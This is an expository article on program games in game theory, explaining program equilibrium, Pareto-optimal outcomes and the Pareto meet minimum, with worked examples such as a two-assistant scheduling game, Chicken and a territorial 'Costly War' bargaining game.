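# Pareto-optimal outcomes and the range of demands in program games

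## What are program games, and what makes an outcome Pareto-optimal?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the text of the other programs as input and returns an action for its player. Game theorists use the model to study conditional commitments, which are promises of the form "I will do this if you have bound yourself to do that". Legal contracts and a shop's pledge to match any competitor's price are examples. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, extend the idea to company bylaws and national constitutions.

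Players who can read each other's commitments can often avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone, but they may still disagree about which of the better outcomes to choose. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal, after Vilfredo Pareto, or efficient, when no change could benefit one player without harming another. Many games have several efficient outcomes, and the players usually rank them differently. How much a player can demand, and how much is lost when two players demand too much, depend on these rankings.

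### From programs to actions

Every program game is built on an ordinary game, called the base game. The base game consists of the players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player values a result. When chance is involved, players care about their average payoff.

Two players submit programs *p*₁ and *p*₂, which together form the program profile (*p*₁, *p*₂). Player 1's program takes the text of player 2's program as input and returns the action *p*₁(*p*₂). Player 2's program likewise returns *p*₂(*p*₁). The players then take these actions in the base game and receive the resulting payoffs. They submit their programs at the same time, so neither player sees the other's program before choosing their own.

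The rule gives a result only if both programs finish running. Two programs that each begin by simulating the other would run forever. Most authors therefore assume that all permitted programs halt against each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, ensures this by using a programming language without loops. As an alternative, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows treating a program that never halts as if it had returned some default action.

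A program also responds to the other program rather than to the action it produces, which matters because responding to actions can create a contradiction. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. The contradiction could not arise if each advertisement instead had to set a definite price for every advertisement the rival might place.

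### The program that cooperates with its own copy

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the base game, meaning the only pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other.

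Now suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which Tennenholtz named a program equilibrium. This works because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, a point Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann's work on computer design in the 1940s.

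The program predates Tennenholtz's work. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025), credit it to an unpublished 1984 paper by the economist Preston McAfee. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), also list J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) among those who studied the setting before Tennenholtz.

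The copy-checking program is brittle. Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that if one player writes the rule in C++ and the other in Python, the two programs defect against each other. Later researchers built more robust programs that either search for a proof that the other program will cooperate or simulate it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues prove. Readable code adds ways to cooperate, but the players still have to settle on the same one.

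### Which payoffs an equilibrium can reach

Tennenholtz's main theorem shows how many ways there are. It uses the idea of a security level, the payoff a player can guarantee itself in the base game whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the security level is 1, because a player who defects never gets less. (Tennenholtz defines the threshold from the opposite side, as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. With two players who may randomize, the two definitions give the same number.)

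The theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least its security level. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them in the base game, each randomizing independently if necessary.

The proof constructs a single program for everyone to submit. The program contains each player's part in some target outcome and, for each player, a punishment that the others can use to hold that player to its security level. Every copy compares the submitted texts. If they all match, each copy plays its owner's part in the target outcome. If one player's text differs, the other copies punish that player. A player who deviates therefore gets at most its security level, and the target outcome pays at least that much. No equilibrium can pay a player less than its security level, since the player could switch to a program that guarantees it.

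The theorem therefore allows many outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, player 1 could always cooperate while player 2 cooperates only three times in four, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. This unequal outcome is a program equilibrium, just as mutual cooperation is. Economists call this kind of theorem a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games. Folk theorems are weak as predictions because they rule out very little.

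### Efficient outcomes and the frontier

One way to narrow the set of outcomes is to discard any that allow a Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. The remaining outcomes are called Pareto-optimal, or efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is not efficient because mutual cooperation is better for both players. The other three outcomes are efficient, including the two in which one player gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so an efficient outcome can be unfair.

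The feasible set contains every payoff combination the players can reach, and the frontier is the part of it that belongs to efficient outcomes. The Scheduling Game, from DiGiovanni and colleagues, illustrates both. Two people each use an AI assistant to arrange a meeting between them. The assistants choose from three time slots, and the meeting happens only if both pick the same one. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

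| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 likes slot 1 best, player 2 likes slot 2 best, and both would rather meet at slot 3 than not meet. Slot 3 is inefficient because moving to slot 1 raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 3 without lowering player 2's. If the players can only pick slots, the frontier is the two points (3,1) and (1,3).

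Lotteries over these outcomes can produce any average payoffs between them, provided the players share the lottery. Suppose each assistant tosses its own coin to choose between slots 1 and 2. They meet only half the time, and each player averages 1, no better than slot 3. If both assistants follow the same coin toss, they always meet and each player averages 2.

Kalai and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz's theorem covers only independent randomizing, and players can sometimes do much better by randomizing jointly. In a contest they describe, a player who fights while the other gives in gets 10, and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2 on average. A shared coin toss to decide who gives in would give each player an average of 5. With independent randomizing, the best equal payoff the theorem allows is 3⅛.

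Their own theorem removes the restriction for two players without needing an outside referee to toss the coin. Each player submits a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the procedure adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. If either player picks its number uniformly at random, that fraction is also uniformly random, whatever the other picked. When both do so, neither can bias the draw. If the descriptions differ, both players take their fallback actions, which in equilibrium are chosen to hold the other player to that player's security level. Every feasible payoff pair that gives both players at least their security levels can then be reached in equilibrium, including pairs that require a shared lottery.

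With shared lotteries, the feasible set of the Scheduling Game is a solid triangle with corners at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,3), where player 1's payoff is listed first. Slot 3 gives (1,1), which is inside the triangle. The frontier is the side from (1,3) to (3,1). Payoffs on it add up to 4, so whatever one player gains by moving along it, the other loses. The Pareto meet minimum is the pair of the players' lowest payoffs on the frontier, which here is (1,1).

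The security levels are lower. If player 1 picks slot 1 with probability 1/7 and slots 2 and 3 with probability 3/7 each, its average payoff is 3/7 whatever player 2 does, and no other mixture guarantees more. By symmetry, player 2 can also guarantee 3/7. Without randomizing, neither player can guarantee more than 0. Every outcome on the frontier gives both players more than 3/7, and so does slot 3, so the folk theorems leave the choice between slot 1 and slot 2 open.

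### Demands, conflict and subjective equilibrium

A demand is the payoff or outcome that a player's program requires before it will agree. In the Scheduling Game, player 1's program "always slot 1" demands (3,1). If player 2 submits "always slot 2", the players don't meet and both get a payoff of 0. This is the conflict outcome, which results when the demands cannot all be met. DiGiovanni and colleagues also have more serious bargaining in mind, over climate policy, nuclear proliferation and military disputes.

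Nash equilibrium is a poor tool for studying such failures. The pair "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" is not a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 would do better by switching to slot 2 and getting 1. Assuming that players reach a Nash equilibrium therefore rules out this clash. Some Nash equilibria do involve clashes by chance. If each player picks its favorite slot with probability 3/4 and the other player's favorite with probability 1/4, neither can gain by changing, and they miss each other five times in eight. But each player is then exactly right about the other's odds, whereas the troubling clashes are those in which players misjudge each other.

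Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, derive sufficient conditions for Nash equilibrium from what the players know and believe about the game and about each other's rationality, actions and beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer (1995), in *Subjective games and equilibria*, object that players often can't get the objective knowledge that Nash equilibrium requires. This knowledge is hard to get in a program game because each author must finish writing before seeing the other's code.

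DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore use subjective equilibrium. Each player has beliefs that assign a probability to each program the other might submit. A profile of programs and beliefs is a subjective equilibrium if each player's program maximizes that player's expected payoff according to its own beliefs. The beliefs need not be true. Suppose each player thinks the other's program is equally likely to give in to a flat demand or to refuse. Holding out then has an expected payoff of 1.5, and giving in has a payoff of 1. Both players hold out, which is a subjective equilibrium, and both get 0.

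The term originally had a stricter meaning. Kalai and Lehrer (1991), in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, also required actual play to match what the players' beliefs predict, so that experience can only confirm those beliefs. They studied games that repeat without end, where players have time to learn, and proved that under this condition, if everyone can observe all the moves, behavior comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium. The definition in DiGiovanni and colleagues drops the condition. Otherwise, the clash just described would not count as an equilibrium, because each player expected a meeting half the time and none took place. In a game played once, players have no chance to correct their beliefs from experience.

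Subjective equilibrium is a very permissive concept, since a suitable belief can justify almost any demand. We therefore learn little from knowing that a program appears in one. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept this and aim for a stronger result. They try to show that, for any beliefs that satisfy certain assumptions, a player expects to do at least as well with a program of a particular design as with the program it would otherwise have submitted. The result depends on those assumptions about beliefs, but the players do not have to guess right about each other.

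## How does the ranking of efficient outcomes set the range of demands?

A suitable belief can justify almost any demand, but it can't make the demand achievable. In the Scheduling Game, a player who expects the other to give in may insist on a payoff of 3 and sometimes get it, but a player who insists on 4 will never get it. There is also a payoff below which lowering a demand further doesn't let the other player get any more. Both limits follow from the order in which the players rank the efficient outcomes.

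### Why two players rank the efficient outcomes in opposite orders

If player 1 prefers one efficient outcome, *a*, to another, *b*, then player 2 must prefer *b* to *a*. Otherwise, moving from *b* to *a* would benefit player 1 without harming player 2. This would be a Pareto improvement, so *b* would not be efficient.

The same argument applies to ties. If player 1 is indifferent between *a* and *b*, so is player 2, since otherwise switching to the one player 2 prefers would make player 2 better off without making player 1 worse off. Player 2's ranking of the efficient outcomes is therefore the reverse of player 1's. The players may still agree about other outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, for example, both would rather meet at slot 3 than not meet.

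It follows that the efficient outcome player 1 likes least is player 2's favorite efficient outcome, and the reverse. This favorite also pays player 2 as much as any feasible outcome does. To see why, take all the outcomes that give player 2 its highest feasible payoff, and pick the one that is best for player 1. No change to that outcome could raise player 2's payoff, and any change that raised player 1's would lower player 2's. The outcome is therefore efficient. (The argument needs a highest payoff to exist, which it always does if each player has finitely many actions.)

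Player 1's lowest efficient payoff is therefore the most player 1 can get while player 2 gets its best feasible payoff, so we can find it without listing the whole frontier.

The words "the most" matter when several outcomes tie as player 2's favorite. Suppose the assistants in the Scheduling Game could also choose a fourth slot, with payoffs (0,3). Player 2 likes slots 2 and 4 equally, but slot 4 is inefficient because moving to slot 2 raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 1 without lowering player 2's. Player 1's lowest efficient payoff is therefore still 1.

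Now suppose slot 4 pays player 2 slightly more, say 3.1, which raises player 2's best payoff by 0.1. Slot 4 becomes player 2's only favorite, so it is efficient. Player 1's lowest efficient payoff, which is the bottom of player 1's range, drops from 1 to 0.

The argument also depends on a strict definition of efficiency. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from weak efficiency, which requires only that no other outcome be better on every measure. Under weak efficiency, the (0,3) slot would count as efficient, since no outcome is better for both players. The players would then no longer rank the efficient outcomes in opposite orders, because player 1 prefers slot 2 to slot 4 and player 2 is indifferent between them. The opposite ranking can also fail with three players,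 since two of them may prefer the same efficient outcome at the third's expense.

### The Pareto meet and its minimum

Let *E* be the set of efficient outcomes, and let *u*₁(*a*) and *u*₂(*a*) be the players' payoffs in outcome *a*. DiGiovanni and colleagues define the Pareto meet minimum, or PMM, as the pair (*m*₁, *m*₂), where

*m*₁ = the minimum of *u*₁(*a*) over all *a* in *E*,

*m*₂ = the minimum of *u*₂(*a*) over all *a* in *E*.

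The Pareto meet is the set of feasible outcomes that give player 1 at least *m*₁ and player 2 at least *m*₂. It contains every efficient outcome and often some inefficient ones. The terms come from Rabin's *A Model of Pre-Game Communication* (1994), which uses efficient Nash equilibria rather than all efficient outcomes.

The two minimums usually come from different outcomes. The minimum *m*₁ is player 1's payoff in player 2's favorite outcome, and *m*₂ is player 2's payoff in player 1's favorite. The PMM combines these two payoffs, so it is inefficient whenever the players have different favorites, and there may be no feasible outcome that gives each player exactly their minimum.

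In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the PMM as the best point from which each player could move to its own favorite outcome without lowering the other's payoff. This agrees with the formal definition. Player 1's favorite gives player 2 *m*₂, so moving there lowers player 2's payoff unless player 2 started with *m*₂ or less. Likewise, moving to player 2's favorite lowers player 1's payoff unless player 1 started with *m*₁ or less. The best point that satisfies both conditions is (*m*₁, *m*₂).

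Researchers in multi-objective optimization, the study of choices judged by several measures at once, such as cost and safety, call this point the nadir point. They call the combination of the best values the ideal point. For two players, the ideal point is (*h*₁, *h*₂), the players' highest feasible payoffs. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for such problems, places every efficient option in the box between these two points. It treats higher values as better, as in a game.

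According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), only efficient options count toward the nadir point, and the worst value among all options can be much worse. In a game, a terrible conflict outcome therefore doesn't lower the PMM. The textbook also covers cases with more than two measures, where optimizing each measure separately no longer yields the nadir point, so games of three or more players need more care.

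Finding the PMM doesn't require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. Auger and colleagues prove that the efficient set stays the same under any order-preserving transformation of a measure. If we multiplied all of player 1's payoffs by ten, the same outcomes would be efficient, and player 1 would still like the same efficient outcome least. The outcome with the highest total payoff, however, could change. When players use lotteries, the transformation must also preserve the ranking of average payoffs, as multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant does.

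### What the range allows

In efficient outcomes, player 1's payoff lies between *m*₁ and *h*₁, and player 2's lies between *m*₂ and *h*₂. Because the players rank these outcomes in opposite order, player 2 gets *m*₂ when player 1 gets *h*₁, and player 1 gets *m*₁ when player 2 gets *h*₂. So the highest demand that player 1 could have met leaves player 2 at its minimum. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni therefore describes a guarantee of this minimum as leaving no player worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands.

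The rules of a program game allow a player to demand more than the upper end of the range, but the player can't get it. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 could submit a program that demands a payoff of 3.5. No outcome gives player 1 more than 3, so the demand fails whatever program player 2 submits.

A player may also ask for less than its minimum, and may end up with less, but no efficient agreement requires it to accept less. To see the effect of a lower demand, let *f*(*x*) be the most player 2 can get when player 1 gets at least *x*. In the Scheduling Game with shared lotteries, *f*(*x*) = 4 − *x* for *x* between 1 and 3. If player 1 lowers its demand from 2 to 1.5, the most player 2 can get rises from 2 to 2.5.

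For demands below 1, player 2's best possible payoff *f*(*x*) stays at 3, because player 2 can already get its favorite outcome when player 1 demands 1. If player 1 lowers its demand from 1 to 0, it would accept additional outcomes, but all of them are inefficient. In the version with a fourth slot paying (0,3), for instance, player 1 would accept 0 instead of 1 with no benefit to player 2.

Two demands can each lie within the players' ranges and still be incompatible. In the Scheduling Game, each player can get 2.5 in some efficient outcome, but they can't both get 2.5 at once, because payoffs on the frontier add up to 4. Demands *x* and *y* are compatible only if *y* is no greater than *f*(*x*). The box between the PMM and the ideal point therefore contains many payoff pairs that the players can't reach, including the ideal point, (3,3), where each player would get the payoff from their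 favorite outcome.

When demands clash, a player can end up below its minimum. If both programs demand 2.5 and the assistants fail to meet, each player gets 0 rather than 1. The minimum restricts only the efficient agreements, so a player needs a further arrangement to guarantee that minimum after a clash.

### The range in three games

In the Scheduling Game, player 2 gets its highest payoff, 3, only at slot 2, where player 1 gets 1, so *m*₁ = 1. Player 1 likewise gets its highest payoff, 3, only at slot 1, where player 2 gets 1, so *m*₂ = 1. Each player's range of demands therefore runs from 1 to 3.

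Shared lotteries leave the PMM at (1,1), and they leave it unchanged in every other two-player game with finitely many actions. A lottery can give player 2 its best payoff only if every outcome it might select does. None of those outcomes gives player 1 more than *m*₁, so the lottery can't either. The same reasoning applies with the players reversed.

Lotteries do change the Pareto meet, expanding it from the three meetings at slots 1, 2 and 3 to the triangle with corners (1,1), (3,1) and (1,3). This triangle covers half the area of the feasible set. Slot 3 is the corner at the PMM.

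In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each chooses to swerve or drive straight. Each most wants to drive straight while the other swerves, but they crash if neither swerves. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: swerve | Player 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1: straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every outcome except the crash is efficient. Player 1 ranks them (4,1), then (3,3), then (1,4), and player 2 ranks them in the opposite order. Player 2 gets its highest payoff, 4, only when player 1 swerves alone and gets 1, so player 1's minimum is 1. By symmetry, player 2's minimum is also 1. The PMM is again (1,1), and each player's range runs from 1 to 4.

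In the Scheduling Game, one player's gain along the frontier always equals the other's loss. In Chicken, the ratio of gain to loss changes at (3,3). When the outcome moves from (1,4) to (3,3), player 1 gains 2 and player 2 loses only 1. When it moves from (3,3) to (4,1), player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 2. Many people would therefore regard (3,3) as the obvious compromise.

But the compromise doesn't affect the PMM. If both players got 2 when both swerved, the PMM would still be (1,1), because each player's favorite outcome wouldn't change. The range of demands depends only on the two ends of the frontier, so it doesn't reflect how good the agreements in the middle are.

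In the Costly War game from Macé and colleagues, two nations, Aliceland and Bobbesia, can divide a territory worth 100 in any proportion. If they fail to agree, they fight a war with average payoffs of (−50, −50).

If Aliceland receives *x*, Bobbesia receives 100 − *x*. Every such division is efficient, because a larger share for one nation means a smaller share for the other. War is inefficient, because both nations would prefer any division to it. Each nation's best payoff is 100, which leaves the other with 0, so the PMM is (0,0) and each nation's range runs from 0 to 100.

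A deadlier war would leave this range unchanged, because war isn't on the frontier. Changing the possible divisions could alter it. Suppose a province worth 20 must remain with Bobbesia. Aliceland can then get between 0 and 80, and Bobbesia between 20 and 100, so the PMM becomes (0,20). Bobbesia's minimum rises because Aliceland's favorite outcome now leaves Bobbesia with more.

### When the players can reach the minimum

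In the Scheduling Game, the players can get the PMM by meeting at slot 3. In Chicken, none of the four outcomes gives the PMM payoffs of (1,1), but a shared lottery can. Two players with shared lotteries can always reach the PMM if the game has an outcome worse than the PMM for both.

This condition means that both players would rather give in completely than end up with the bad outcome. A driver would rather swerve alone than crash, and in the Costly War game a nation would rather give up the whole territory than fight. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

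A graph of the payoffs, with player 1's on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, shows why the condition is enough. Player 1's favorite efficient outcome, (*h*₁, *m*₂), is directly to the right of the PMM, and player 2's favorite, (*m*₁, *h*₂), is directly above it. The bad outcome, (*d*₁, *d*₂), is below and to the left of the PMM. The PMM therefore lies inside the triangle formed by these three points, so a lottery over the three outcomes can produce the PMM's payoffs on average.

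We can also calculate the lottery. Player 1 loses *m*₁ − *d*₁ relative to its minimum in the bad outcome, and gains *h*₁ − *m*₁ in its favorite. In player 2's favorite, player 1 gets exactly its minimum. For player 1's average to equal *m*₁, its possible gain and loss must cancel out. The probability of player 1's favorite must therefore be *k*₁ times the probability of the bad outcome, where

*k*₁ = (*m*₁ − *d*₁) / (*h*₁ − *m*₁).

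The same formula with player 2's payoffs gives *k*₂. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the bad outcome has probability 1 / (1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂). All three probabilities are positive, so the lottery exists. If the players share a favorite outcome, the formula divides by zero, but that outcome is then itself the PMM, so no lottery is needed.

| Game | Bad outcome | PMM | Chance of bad outcome | Chance of each player's favorite |
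|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | No meeting: (0,0) | (1,1) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chicken | Crash: (0,0) | (1,1) | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Costly War | War: (−50,−50) | (0,0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In Chicken, for example, player 1 gets 4 with probability 1/5, 1 with probability 1/5, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. The method also works when the bad outcome hurts the players unequally. If Aliceland lost 20 from war and Bobbesia lost 80, the lottery would still lead to war half the time. Aliceland would get the whole territory with probability 1/10 and Bobbesia with probability 4/10, and both would again average 0.

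The PMM specifies only how much each player gets on average, so other lotteries can produce the same payoffs. In Chicken, for example, the players could both swerve with probability 1/3 and crash with probability 2/3. The PMM can also be far from a good result. In the Costly War game, its payoff of 0 leaves each nation 50 better off than war but 50 worse off than an even division.

If the PMM is feasible, so is every point in the triangle formed by it and the two players' favorite outcomes, because the players can use lotteries over those three points. They can therefore raise one player's payoff above its PMM level while holding the other's fixed. The programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues design to guarantee the PMM use such improvements. Their proof assumes continuous action sets to ensure that these improvements exist, and they argue that this assumption loses little generality because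 programs can coordinate their randomizing.

Even with shared lotteries, players may be unable to achieve the PMM if no outcome is bad enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the PMM is (0,0), but the players' payoffs add up to at least 2 in every outcome, so no lottery can give both players 0.

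## When does the least-preferred efficient outcome protect a player, and when does it not?

Guaranteeing a player the PMM helps only if they could otherwise end up with less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player could, because the PMM is (0,0) and no outcome gives either player less than 0. In other games, the value of the guarantee depends on whether conflict is worse for a player than giving in completely.

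### When conflict is worse than giving in

In the Costly War game, where two nations divide a territory worth 100, the PMM is (0,0) and war leaves each nation with −50. Guaranteeing the PMM would leave each nation 50 better off than war would.

Now suppose that nations that fail to agree leave the territory empty instead of fighting, so each gets 0. They still waste the full 100, but a guarantee of the PMM adds nothing, because a nation that gives up the whole territory also gets 0.

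The PMM can still help when conflict does no damage beyond a missed deal. In the Scheduling Game, assistants who fail to agree lose only the meeting. The PMM raises each player's payoff from 0 to 1, because even the other player's favorite slot is worth 1. How much the PMM helps depends on how much a player still has after giving in.

If player 1 gets *d*₁ in conflict, the guarantee is worth *m*₁ − *d*₁ to it when that number is positive, and nothing otherwise. The same test applies to player 2 with its own payoffs, so the guarantee may protect only one of them. Suppose Aliceland expects 10 from a war in which Bobbesia expects −50. Aliceland would rather fight than give up everything, so the guarantee is worth nothing to it, but it leaves Bobbesia 50 better off. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player gets at least the larger of its PMM payoff and its payoff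 from the default programs. Here that would be 10 for Aliceland and 0 for Bobbesia.

Like the PMM, this test doesn't require comparing the players' payoffs, so two savings of 50 don't show that both nations benefit equally.

A player can sometimes secure its PMM payoff without any guarantee. In Chicken, a driver who swerves always gets at least 1. But swerving gives up any chance of 4, and a driver who goes straight to get 4 risks a crash. With the guarantee, the driver could demand 4 and still get at least 1.

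### Why the minimum is empty in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The PMM is low in the Prisoner's Dilemma because one-sided defection is efficient. The defector gets 3, more than in any other outcome, and the cooperator gets 0.

The PMM is therefore below both players' security levels, which are 1. Even mutual defection pays each player 1 more than the PMM. Macé and colleagues say their guarantee holds for any game in which the players know each other's payoffs and possible strategies. It holds trivially in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player can secure more than the PMM just by defecting.

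Giving in completely here means cooperating while the other player defects. A player who can defect has no reason to accept that, so it is unclear whether such outcomes should count when we look for a player's minimum.

### Which efficient outcomes should count?

DiGiovanni and colleagues count every efficient outcome when finding each player's minimum. Fukuda and Kamada (2020), in *Negotiations with Limited Specifiability*, count only those that are individually rational, meaning that they give every player at least what it would get if the negotiation failed. A simplified version of one of their examples has three possible agreements, with payoffs (10,3), (7,10) and (4,5), and a disagreement payoff of 0 for each player. The agreement (4,5) is inefficient because both players prefer (7,10). Player 1's lowest payoff in the other two is 7 and player 2's is 3, so the minimum is (7,3). If player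 1 could get 8 without an agreement, it would reject (7,10), and the minimum would rise to (10,3), the only efficient agreement left.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can set the cutoff at the security level of 1, which is also each player's payoff from mutual defection. If the players can't randomize, mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome that gives both at least 1, so the minimum is (2,2).

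Randomizing lowers the minimum. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, their average payoffs are 1 and 2.5. This outcome and its mirror image are both efficient, so the minimum falls to (1,1), and the players can demand unequal outcomes that weren't available before. Under DiGiovanni and colleagues' definition, by contrast, lotteries don't change the minimum of a two-player game.

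Rabin uses efficient Nash equilibria because he studies players who can talk before a game but can't bind themselves. His follow-up paper, *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, describes the earlier model as one in which players can agree to play any Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only one is mutual defection, so the minimum is (1,1). (Efficient here has to mean efficient compared with other equilibria. Rabin's theorem covers every game, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has no equilibrium that is efficient among all outcomes.)

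| Outcomes that count | Used by | Minimum without randomizing | Minimum with randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All efficient outcomes | DiGiovanni and colleagues | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| Efficient outcomes that pay each player at least a cutoff (here 1) | Fukuda and Kamada | (2,2) | (1,1) |
| Efficient Nash equilibria of the base game | Rabin | (1,1) | (1,1) |

The Scheduling Game and Chicken hide these differences, because all three definitions give (1,1) in both games.

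Rabin's set is too narrow for program games because programs can enforce mutual cooperation. If we applied Rabin's definition to the program game instead of the base game, Tennenholtz's theorem would give us the efficient outcomes at or above the security levels. This set seems to better describe what a well-informed player would accept.

But every efficient outcome should count when we ask what renegotiation can guarantee. Suppose player 1 wrongly expects player 2 to reward unconditional cooperation. Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects, and player 1 gets 0, which is less than its security level. The outcome is already efficient, so no Pareto improvement can help player 1. Programs that only make Pareto improvements therefore can't guarantee a player more than its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, unless something rules out the programs that lead to that payoff.

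The choice also matters less than the table suggests when two players can share lotteries, which leave no gaps in the frontier. If we exclude the efficient outcomes that a player likes less than conflict, the player's minimum becomes the larger of its PMM payoff and its conflict payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee the same amount when the default programs lead to conflict. For instance, if both default programs would defect, each player gets at least 1 under either definition.

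### What changes with three players

With two players, one player's least-preferred efficient outcome is always the other's favorite, as Auger and colleagues also prove for optimization problems with two measures. This can fail with three players, because an outcome can be worse for player 1 than player 2's favorite and still be efficient if it pays player 3 more. Consider a game with four possible agreements:

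| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four agreements are efficient. A is player 1's favorite, B is player 2's and C is player 3's. Player 1's worst efficient outcome is D, which is nobody's favorite and gives player 1 only 1. Looking only at the favorites would miss this, because player 1 gets at least 2 in each of them. D is a compromise between players 2 and 3 at player 1's expense. Moving from D to B would help players 1 and 2 but hurt player 3, and moving from D to C would help players 1 and 3 but hurt player 2.

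The PMM is therefore (1,2,2), and guaranteeing it would protect player 1 less than the other players' favorite outcomes suggest. Player 1 would get 2 by giving in to player 2 alone or to player 3 alone, but could get only 1 by giving in completely, which means letting the other two settle on whatever suits them both.

Shared lotteries can also change the PMM when there are three players. Suppose D's payoffs were (1, 3, 3) instead. D would still be efficient without lotteries, but a coin toss between B and C gives average payoffs of (2, 3.5, 3.5), which all three players prefer to the new D. Allowing lotteries would therefore make D inefficient and raise player 1's minimum from 1 to 2. In the original game, D remains efficient even with lotteries because players 2 and 3 get 8 between them, more than any lottery over the other outcomes can give them.

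Three players may also be unable to reach the PMM, even if conflict is worse than the PMM for all of them. Suppose three people choose between two meeting times. One gives them payoffs of (1,3,2) and the other (3,1,1), and everyone gets 0 if they don't meet. Each player's lowest efficient payoff is 1, so the PMM is (1,1,1). A lottery that gives players 1 and 2 an average of exactly 1 each must select each meeting time with probability 1/4 and no meeting with probability 1/2. Player 3 then averages only 3/4.

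This affects the proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who write that games with more than two players pose no qualitatively new challenges. When the defaults lead to conflict, their proof needs an outcome for each player that gives that player at least its minimum and every other player exactly theirs. They assume that continuous action sets provide such outcomes. Player 3 has no such outcome in this example, even with shared lotteries, so the assumption restricts which games with three or more players the proof covers.

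### Why the minimum is hard to compute for many players

Researchers in multi-objective optimization call the PMM the nadir point. They have long known that calculating it from only the best option for each measure can give the wrong answer. The usual shortcut does this by taking the worst score among those options on each measure. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) defines the nadir point this way, but notes that other authors call the result a pseudo-nadir point to distinguish it from the real one.

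*A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) states that the two points coincide for two measures but not for more, and that the shortcut can give values that are too high or too low. In the game with outcomes A to D, the shortcut gives player 1 a minimum of 2, which is too high.

Ties can make a player's calculated minimum too low, even with two players. *Exact and heuristic approaches for multi-objective garbage accumulation points location* (2021), a study of where to put waste collection points, warns that the list may include inefficient options when several options tie for best on one measure. In the version of the Scheduling Game with a fourth slot paying (0,3), a search for player 2's favorite might return slot 4 instead of slot 2, which would make player 1's minimum 0 instead of 1.

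The same study rejects another shortcut, searching directly for the worst value of each measure. In a game, this search could return the conflict payoff, which would make the guarantee appear worthless.

The correct calculation has to compare each outcome with every alternative to establish which ones are efficient. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl (2000), in *Nadir Values*, call the problem easy for two measures and very difficult in general. They later described a method that works through smaller problems with fewer measures. It is valid for any number of measures but practical for three.

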